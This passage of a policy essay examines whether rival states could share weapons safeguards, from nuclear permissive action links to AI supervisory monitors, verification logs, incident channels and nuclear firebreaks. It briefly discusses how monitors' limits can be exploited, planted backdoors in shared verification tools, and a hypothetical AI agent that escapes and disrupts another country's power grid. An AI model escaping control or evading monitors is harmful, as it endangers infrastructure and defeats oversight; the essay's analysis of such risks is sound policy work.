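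However, the safeguards in the Russian case may have been less complex than Ding's label suggests. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed the two countries to exchange only unclassified information. They could discuss safety during dismantling, ways to protect warheads "through external means", and criteria for publishing material about warhead design. External means include stronger containers and better alarms, but not a lock inside the firing circuit.

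The agreement let the two sides add subjects later and had rules for handling sensitive but unclassified information, so the engineers may have gone beyond the original list. On paper, though, Russia received help with protecting the outside of a warhead, while China had asked for help with a device that works inside the weapon system. This weakens the comparison, because the success of the work with Russia does not show that trust would have been enough to share what China wanted.

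Trust also declined after the agreement. Roger Hagengruber, who had started Sandia's programme, said the US government became too involved and wasted money, and some companies and former officials exploited the work for personal gain. He thought this had encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line.

### Covert help to France

Ding counts France, which is not one of the four cases, among the countries that received American safety and security technology. John Morse, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1971 that he found it "hard to understand why we have not pressed this matter before". In the following years, American scientists secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons, including their safety. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in 1989.

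The Americans used a method called negative guidance to avoid handing over designs. French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. An American engineer could pass on a good deal of experience this way. For example, if a French team proposed two ways to protect a detonator from stray current, ruling one out might save the team a year of experiments.

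This method required the French to reveal their plans. They might accept that requirement from an ally, but China or Pakistan probably would not. The French case also suggests that governments with enough political will can share know-how before their engineers have spent years working together. However, the two countries had motives beyond safety, since the help also covered missiles and warhead design.

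### Other explanations

One competing explanation is that helping a country secure its nuclear weapons looks like approval of them and may encourage other countries to build their own. This could explain American caution towards Pakistan, which had only just tested its weapons. It is less convincing for China, which had been a nuclear power since 1964.

Another possible reason for withholding safeguards is that a state with safer weapons may take more risks with them, as American generals did in Europe. A government that keeps warheads and missiles apart might put them together if it trusts the locks. But this risk arises whether a state receives a finished lock or only the idea for one, so it does not easily explain why Washington publicised the idea to the Soviet Union in 1962 but refused to help China with the device.

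Domestic politics is a stronger rival explanation. The Cox Report ended cooperation with China, and Hecker describes officials worrying about espionage years before the report appeared. The work with Russia also met resistance, according to David Nokes, who led Sandia's side of it and said that the American bureaucracy "was geared to preventing collaboration with the Russians". But Congress had passed a law to help secure the former Soviet arsenal, and leaders in both countries supported the work.

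Russia was also closer than China to the United States in nuclear weapons experience. Hecker notes that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Russian engineers therefore had less to gain than Chinese engineers did from any secret an American let slip. This could explain the different outcomes even if the level of trust was the same in both cases.

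The legal case against sharing safeguards depends on the country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, but it counts any state that tested before 1967 as a nuclear power, which includes China but not Pakistan. The reason officials gave Agnew was therefore weak for China. American law on secret weapons data was a more serious obstacle, but it would also have applied to France, where negative guidance was a way around it.

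Ding does not deny that these motives matter, but he argues that they do not explain how a transfer takes place or why a willing supplier may be unable to complete one. Pakistan is his best case, because the same government gave it basic equipment, such as night-vision goggles, and withheld complex devices at about the same time. Broad political hostility cannot explain that difference, but secrecy law might, because the goggles reveal nothing about a warhead.

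### How much four cases can show

The cases fit Ding's argument, but they differ in many other ways. The only successful transfer of what he calls complex technology was to a country whose state had just collapsed, whose laboratories needed money, and whose weapons frightened Congress. One such case is not enough to separate the effect of trust between engineers from the effects of fear and funding.

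The United States was also the supplier in all four cases, and another supplier might behave differently. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, and by 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with permissive action links. If they were right, China got from Russia within about two years what the United States had refused to provide for more than a decade. But the Russian sources that Hecker later reviewed mostly describe joint work on weapons science rather than on safety.

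Because help with safeguards can be kept secret, it is harder to be certain that a country withheld it than that a country shared it. American help to France stayed hidden for well over a decade, and a researcher who studied France in 1980 might have concluded that it had received none. Records that are still classified could change the account of China or Pakistan.

It is also hard to know whether sharing made anyone safer, because recipients rarely disclose what they installed. China made some improvements without American help. According to Hecker, it claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash, in its last nuclear test in July 1996. The evidence is better for the protection of nuclear materials. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive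 sources, and a training centre they had planned together opened in 2016. The security equipment was comparatively simple, and Chinese civilian institutes could receive it without discussing warheads.

Later writers have used Ding's findings more than they have tested them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents his conclusions about complexity and trust as possible lessons for AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of the locks that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns that help with safety may also improve a rival's capabilities, and suggests that exchanges on managing risks or reporting incidents may be safer than technical work.

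## What AI safety research states might share

In 1962 an American official could describe the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons, in a public speech without revealing a bomb's design. Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, has called for an AI counterpart. It would have to make a rival's weapons less prone to accidental or unauthorised use without making them much more effective in combat.

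CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that American, Chinese and Russian experts could explore "failsafe mechanisms or supervisory algorithms". Sharing might be one-sided, or a rival might exploit it, so the commentary proposes initial exchanges to see whether the approach could work.

### The 2021 recommendation

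The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a more specific proposal in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. Congress had created the Commission to advise it, and Matheny was one of its 15 members. The chapter recommends that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on "proliferation-resistant features" for the more sophisticated autonomous weapons, such as standard ways to stop unauthorised people from using a weapon or reprogramming it by changing key settings. It says the United States could, if appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China, and potentially with other countries. The Commission's official summary of the chapter repeats the advice on features but omits the sentence about sharing them.

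The Commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because it expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. But locks on weapons depend less on such promises, because every government has its own reasons to keep thieves and disobedient officers from using its weapons.

In an endnote, the Commission said it was not sure that AI has an equivalent of the permissive action link, one that would reduce the risk of escalation "without simultaneously significantly increasing the military performance of that system". It wanted officials to consider each technology separately. The permissive action link itself would not have passed this test easily, since American generals moved nuclear weapons closer to the front once they had it. The endnote also dates the sharing with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, about a decade later than Ding's archival study does.

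Governments have since acted more on the Commission's diplomatic proposals than on its engineering ones. It wanted the United States to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The American promise of 2022 and the joint statement with China in 2024 met part of that request. The Commission also wanted the United States to discuss AI in its regular strategic talks with Russia, but those stopped after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. No programme to give Russia or China locks for autonomous weapons has become public.

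### What a rival could learn

The risk of sharing depends on what is shared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about other technologies or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues judged that cooperation was easier on verification research and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They did not compare the benefits, and most of their examples concern civilian AI.

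For weapons, it also matters whether engineers have to pass on practical skill in person. Ding found that this was the obstacle in the nuclear cases. The table applies both considerations to five things states might share.

| What states might share | Main benefit | What a rival could learn | Must engineers work together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and incident lessons | Each side can avoid accidents the other has had | Which systems failed, and in what conditions | No |
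| Test and evaluation methods | Comparable evidence of reliability | How to measure a weapon's performance and then improve it | Sometimes |
| Verification tools | Evidence that the other side keeps an agreement | Details of hardware and security at inspected sites | Yes |
| Designs of supervisory controllers | Fewer dangerous commands reach the motors | Limits that an enemy could trigger on purpose | Only to fit a design to a particular weapon |
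| Code or data from fielded weapons | Little that a design would not provide | What the weapon recognises and what it misses | Usually |

Shared protocols reveal little because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Incident reports can reveal more. If an army reports that its drone misjudged distances whenever the lens fogged up, a rival can check its own lenses, but it also learns when to attack. The army could still give a useful warning without mentioning the weapon or the weather, by reporting only that the monitor and the main controller had relied on the same camera.

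Before exchanging such reports, states would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which incidents to report and to whom. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that never reach the press. The United States could also learn from China's reporting rules. According to RAND, all three AI regulations that China had in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while the US government was still discussing the idea.

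Test methods are more sensitive. The arithmetic of 3,000 trials without a failure is already public, but a set of images that a target classifier gets wrong would give a rival new information. The rival could train its own classifier on those images or paint its vehicles to match them. RAND makes the same point about tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, because developers can also use them to train that ability. Even the instructions testers give can be valuable. Telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models.

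States could avoid much of this by testing the safeguard instead of the weapon. For example, two countries might agree to run their monitors on the same simulated vehicle, with 1,000 dangerous commands and 100,000 harmless ones, and report the missed detections and false alarms. Neither would have to disclose a targeting model. According to Bucknall and colleagues, cooperation on evaluating control and supervision systems does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating models directly. However, a good result on the simulated vehicle would not show that the monitor works on a real one.

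### Sharing a design without its limits

The general design of a supervisory controller is already public, in research papers on Simplex and in the aviation standard for runtime assurance. A government that recommended the design to a rival would reveal almost nothing new, but might persuade the rival's officers to take the idea seriously.

The numbers in a real controller are much more sensitive. Engineers need an armed vehicle's speed, braking strength and response time to set the point at which it brakes before a boundary, and together these describe how well it performs. An enemy who knows the limits can also trigger the fallback on purpose. The Ukrainian jamming unit that held Russian drones in one place needed to know only that they turned back when they lost their signal.

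A coded lock avoids this weakness because its only secret is the code, which the owner can change. A monitor's limits show in how the weapon behaves, and the owner cannot change them freely without making the weapon less safe or less useful. States could therefore share the structure of a monitor and the method for testing it, while each works out its own limits.

States could also share the principles behind locks for drones. Signed orders that expire use published cryptography, and each country would keep its own keys. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for protecting model weights, in which states agree on security standards but keep their own measures secret. They cite international standards for encryption equipment as a precedent. One drawback for intelligence services is that a rival that protects its models better against terrorists also protects them better against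 foreign spies.

Working code and data from fielded weapons are the riskiest to share, because a rival could search the code for flaws and use the training images to find out what the weapon cannot recognise. One possible exception is images of ambulances, hospital ships and field hospitals, which states could exchange to train each other's classifiers to avoid them. An enemy might then disguise a weapon as an ambulance, but the laws of war already forbid this, and medical markings are meant to be recognisable anyway.

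### Whether better reliability helps a rival fight

Imbrie and Kania, who also wrote the CSET commentary, state the main objection to such cooperation in a policy brief. Cooperation on safety may make machine learning more reliable, which would let a rival field AI-enabled weapons more quickly and use them more effectively. For example, an army that holds back a drone because it hits the wrong vehicles would deploy it once someone helps fix the problem.

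RAND compares sharing safety technology to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster driving. It says American officials withheld permissive action links from Pakistan partly because they feared that, with the links, Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness.

The objection is hard to answer for research that improves the learned model itself. A classifier that mistakes fewer ambulances for tanks will probably also find more tanks. RAND gives examples from civilian AI. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but can also teach it any values the developer chooses. Research on how models work internally is largely meant to help people check them, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs.

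The concern that shared safety research could also improve weapons is weaker for safeguards outside the model. A timer that disables a drone at a set time does not help it find targets, and neither does a boundary check or a signature. These safeguards can still make commanders more willing to use the drone, so their effect on accidents depends on how much sooner and how often commanders use it.

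Suppose a rival would field a drone in three years without help and then fly 1,000 missions a month, with two accidents in every 1,000 missions. Over the next five years it would fly for 24 months and have about 48 accidents. If shared safeguards let it field the drone a year earlier but halved the accident rate, it would fly for 36 months and have about 36 accidents. Sharing the safeguards reduces accidents as long as it cuts the rate by more than a third. This calculation leaves out the other half of the objection, that the supplier may one day have to fight a better-equipped enemy.

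The argument that a rival would discover the same things anyway supports sharing principles, published designs and standard cryptography, where there is no lead to lose, but not unpublished research on making models more accurate. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably find most of what American researchers find, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

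Another reply is that some rivals will field unreliable weapons anyway. The Commission noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. More recently, Russia has used Shahed drones that keep searching for targets after losing their guidance. If unreliability does not delay an army, removing it will not make the army act much sooner. Imbrie and Kania left open how sensitive different countries are to safety when they field weapons. This matters because a cautious rival is more likely to install a safeguard but also more likely to have been waiting for one, while a reckless rival would not field weapons sooner but might not install the safeguard either.

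### Hidden controls

A government that accepts a ready-made safeguard from a rival might be giving that rival a way to disable its systems. Pakistan feared this about American nuclear locks, and Chinese officials raised a similar concern about Nvidia's chips in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues describe a related danger in jointly developed inspection tools. One side could plant a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that lets it appear to comply while it breaks the agreement.

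They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Each country could then read the code and build its own copy. That makes a hidden switch much riskier to plant, but a planted flaw can look like an honest mistake. A government that finds a flaw also has a reason to keep quiet, because the rival's weapons would have the same flaw. It could secretly repair its own copy and exploit the flaw in a war.

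The recipient can avoid planted code by writing its own program from a shared specification. Separate teams may still make the same honest mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did, but they would not reproduce a flaw that existed only in the other side's code. However, the specification itself can contain a deliberate flaw, which a program that follows it correctly would reproduce. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a method for generating random numbers, called Dual EC, which cryptographers soon suspected of containing a back door for the National Security Agency. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion.

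Simple safeguards are easier to trust for this reason. A competent engineer can check every line of a boundary monitor's specification, but nobody can check a trained neural network for hidden behaviour with comparable confidence. A trained network would therefore be a poor choice for one state to share with another, even if it worked well in tests.

### Checking that a safeguard is switched on

A state that shares a safeguard will want to know whether the recipient uses it. The Commission concluded in 2021 that nobody could verify compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, because foreign inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice and no army would accept that. Checking a safeguard raises a similar difficulty, and an operator could switch the safeguard off once the inspectors left.

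There is also little to observe of another state's progress in AI from a distance, because it leaves no physical trace like the radioactive particles from a nuclear test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how aircraft with special paper filters collected such particles after the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, and even then some officials in Washington doubted that the test had happened.

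The Commission proposed that weapons keep records that outsiders can authenticate, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. One way to do this would work as follows:

1. A sealed chip in each weapon records when the monitor is on and when it intervenes, and signs every entry.
2. The owner calculates a fingerprint of each day's records, a short number that changes if anyone alters an entry. The owner sends it to the other state and keeps the records.
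3. If the other state suspects a violation on a particular day, it asks to see part of that day's records.
4. Inspectors compare the records with the fingerprint they already hold. If the two do not match, someone has changed the records.

The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the missions, provided the owner first mixes random data into the records. But the method proves only that nobody has edited the records since the owner sent the fingerprint. It cannot show that the chip recorded the truth, or that the owner has no weapons without chips.

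Inspectors could also sample the weapons. If 5 per cent of a large fleet had the safeguard switched off, they would need to examine about 60 weapons chosen at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such weapon. The result would apply only to the day of the inspection, because a software update could switch off every monitor overnight. Physical safeguards are less vulnerable to updates. If an inspector sees that a fuze's battery lasts two hours, they can be fairly sure that no update will make it last two days.

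Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspecting a data centre could also expose details of its hardware and security, and they point to the Open Skies Treaty as a model for limiting what inspectors see. Under the treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using sensors with a resolution agreed in advance. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even a well-designed arrangement may not survive bad relations.

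Verification tools therefore have a mixed record against the criteria in the earlier table. They reveal less than most research because they mainly test claims that a state has already made. But both sides have to trust the tools, so engineers from both may need to develop them together, starting with the basic components. Ding found this kind of contact hard to arrange. The United States and the Soviet Union managed it in 1988, when each measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

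The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think-tank, argues that the whole approach is mistaken because arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. This argument is persuasive against a limit on AI in general, but it applies less to a narrow rule about one kind of weapon, particularly if outsiders can observe whether the weapon complies.

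The Commission proposed such rules in an agreement on autonomous military systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for manoeuvring near each other. For example, states might require armed drone boats to stay 500 metres from crewed warships in peacetime. Each navy could build its own supervisory controller to keep that distance, and the other could check compliance by radar without seeing any code. But a boat that keeps its distance in peacetime might have a different program for war, and an enemy might exploit the rule by using crewed ships to herd drone boats out of a strait.

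### Firebreaks around nuclear weapons

Some proposals for military AI aim to keep automated fighting from leading to nuclear war. The Commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would block specified kinds of escalation unless a person intervened.

In an early-warning system, a tripwire might let software turn on more radars and alert officers by itself, but not change the readiness of any missile. The strongest version is a physical gap, with no electronic connection between the warning software and the equipment that prepares missiles for launch. A firebreak could also forbid autonomous conventional weapons from attacking the radars and satellites that a rival uses to detect a nuclear strike, because the rival might interpret such an attack as the start of a nuclear strike. A state could put large, well-known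 radars on a list of forbidden targets without revealing much, but might not want to name hidden command posts.

Each state can implement these rules itself with little shared engineering. It is harder to be confident that the other side has done so. The Commission described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and thought that promises of human control over nuclear weapons could help even though nobody can verify them. A state that trusts its rival to keep humans in control would have less reason to automate its own forces.

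That reasoning does not apply to a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does. Suppose each state gets 4 if both keep human control and 2 if both automate. A state that keeps human control while its rival automates gets 0. If automating alone is worth 5, a state does better by automating even when it fully trusts its rival to keep human control.

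If automating alone is worth only 3, because an automated force might start a war by mistake, the state's decision depends on how much it trusts its rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps human control. Keeping human control is then worth 4*p* to the state, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The state should keep human control if *p* is above two-thirds. An unverified promise helps in this second case if it raises *p* above that threshold.

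The second case seems closer to the nuclear one, since neither government wants a computer to start a war by mistake. But the Commission acknowledged that leaders might also automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. A political agreement would probably not change their minds. For example, American promises about computers would not have removed the Soviet Union's reason for building Perimeter.

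### Chinese positions

China's government has officially endorsed some of the same safeguards. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend their operation at any time. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it had listed "impossibility for termination" as one of the defining characteristics of such a weapon. A drone with a working abort command would not be an autonomous weapon by that definition, so China could support a ban and still build most of the systems that worry its rivals.

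The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were at first hesitant to say that Beijing would let only humans decide to launch nuclear weapons. The commission also saw growing Chinese interest in formal talks about military AI. President Xi's joint statement with President Biden in 2024 went further than those participants had.

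Some leading Chinese scientists support work on verification. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, joined Western colleagues at an unofficial dialogue in Venice, where participants called for research on ways to check claims about AI systems. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed the first set of voluntary safety commitments made through a research academy under the industry ministry. These commitments cover civilian AI and reveal little about how the Chinese military tests its weapons. The Commission complained that neither China nor Russia had published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

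Some Americans doubt that China's interest in cooperation is sincere. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. After the American proposals to track exported chips, Chinese officials may see offers of shared safety technology as another means of control.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese researchers cooperate more than their governments do. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that a dialogue on governing the most advanced models was up for discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing in May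 2026, mainly because of Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. The article predicts major political obstacles.

After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned their next exchange by November. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The announced arrangements did not commit either government to sharing safeguards.

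Government AI institutes already work together, but without China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. In a pilot exercise, members tested models with shared software from Britain and Singapore. China had no single national institute to join the network, but RAND notes that several Chinese organisations do similar work and that some of their senior staff favour international cooperation. The network could be a template for comparing tests, although its members have worked on civilian AI, not weapons.

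An incident channel could matter most in the first hours after an accident. Suppose an AI agent from one country disrupts another's power grid, and the victim thinks the disruption is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. A government whose agent had escaped by accident would call to explain. But a government that had ordered the attack might also call, to gain time. If it would call in half of such cases, a call raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 67 per cent.

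Signed records would make the call more convincing. If a government that had suffered an accident could always produce them, but a deliberate attacker could forge them only one time in ten, the records would raise the probability of an accident to about 91 per cent. For this to work during a crisis, the two governments would have to agree on the format of the records and exchange the keys for checking signatures before any accident.
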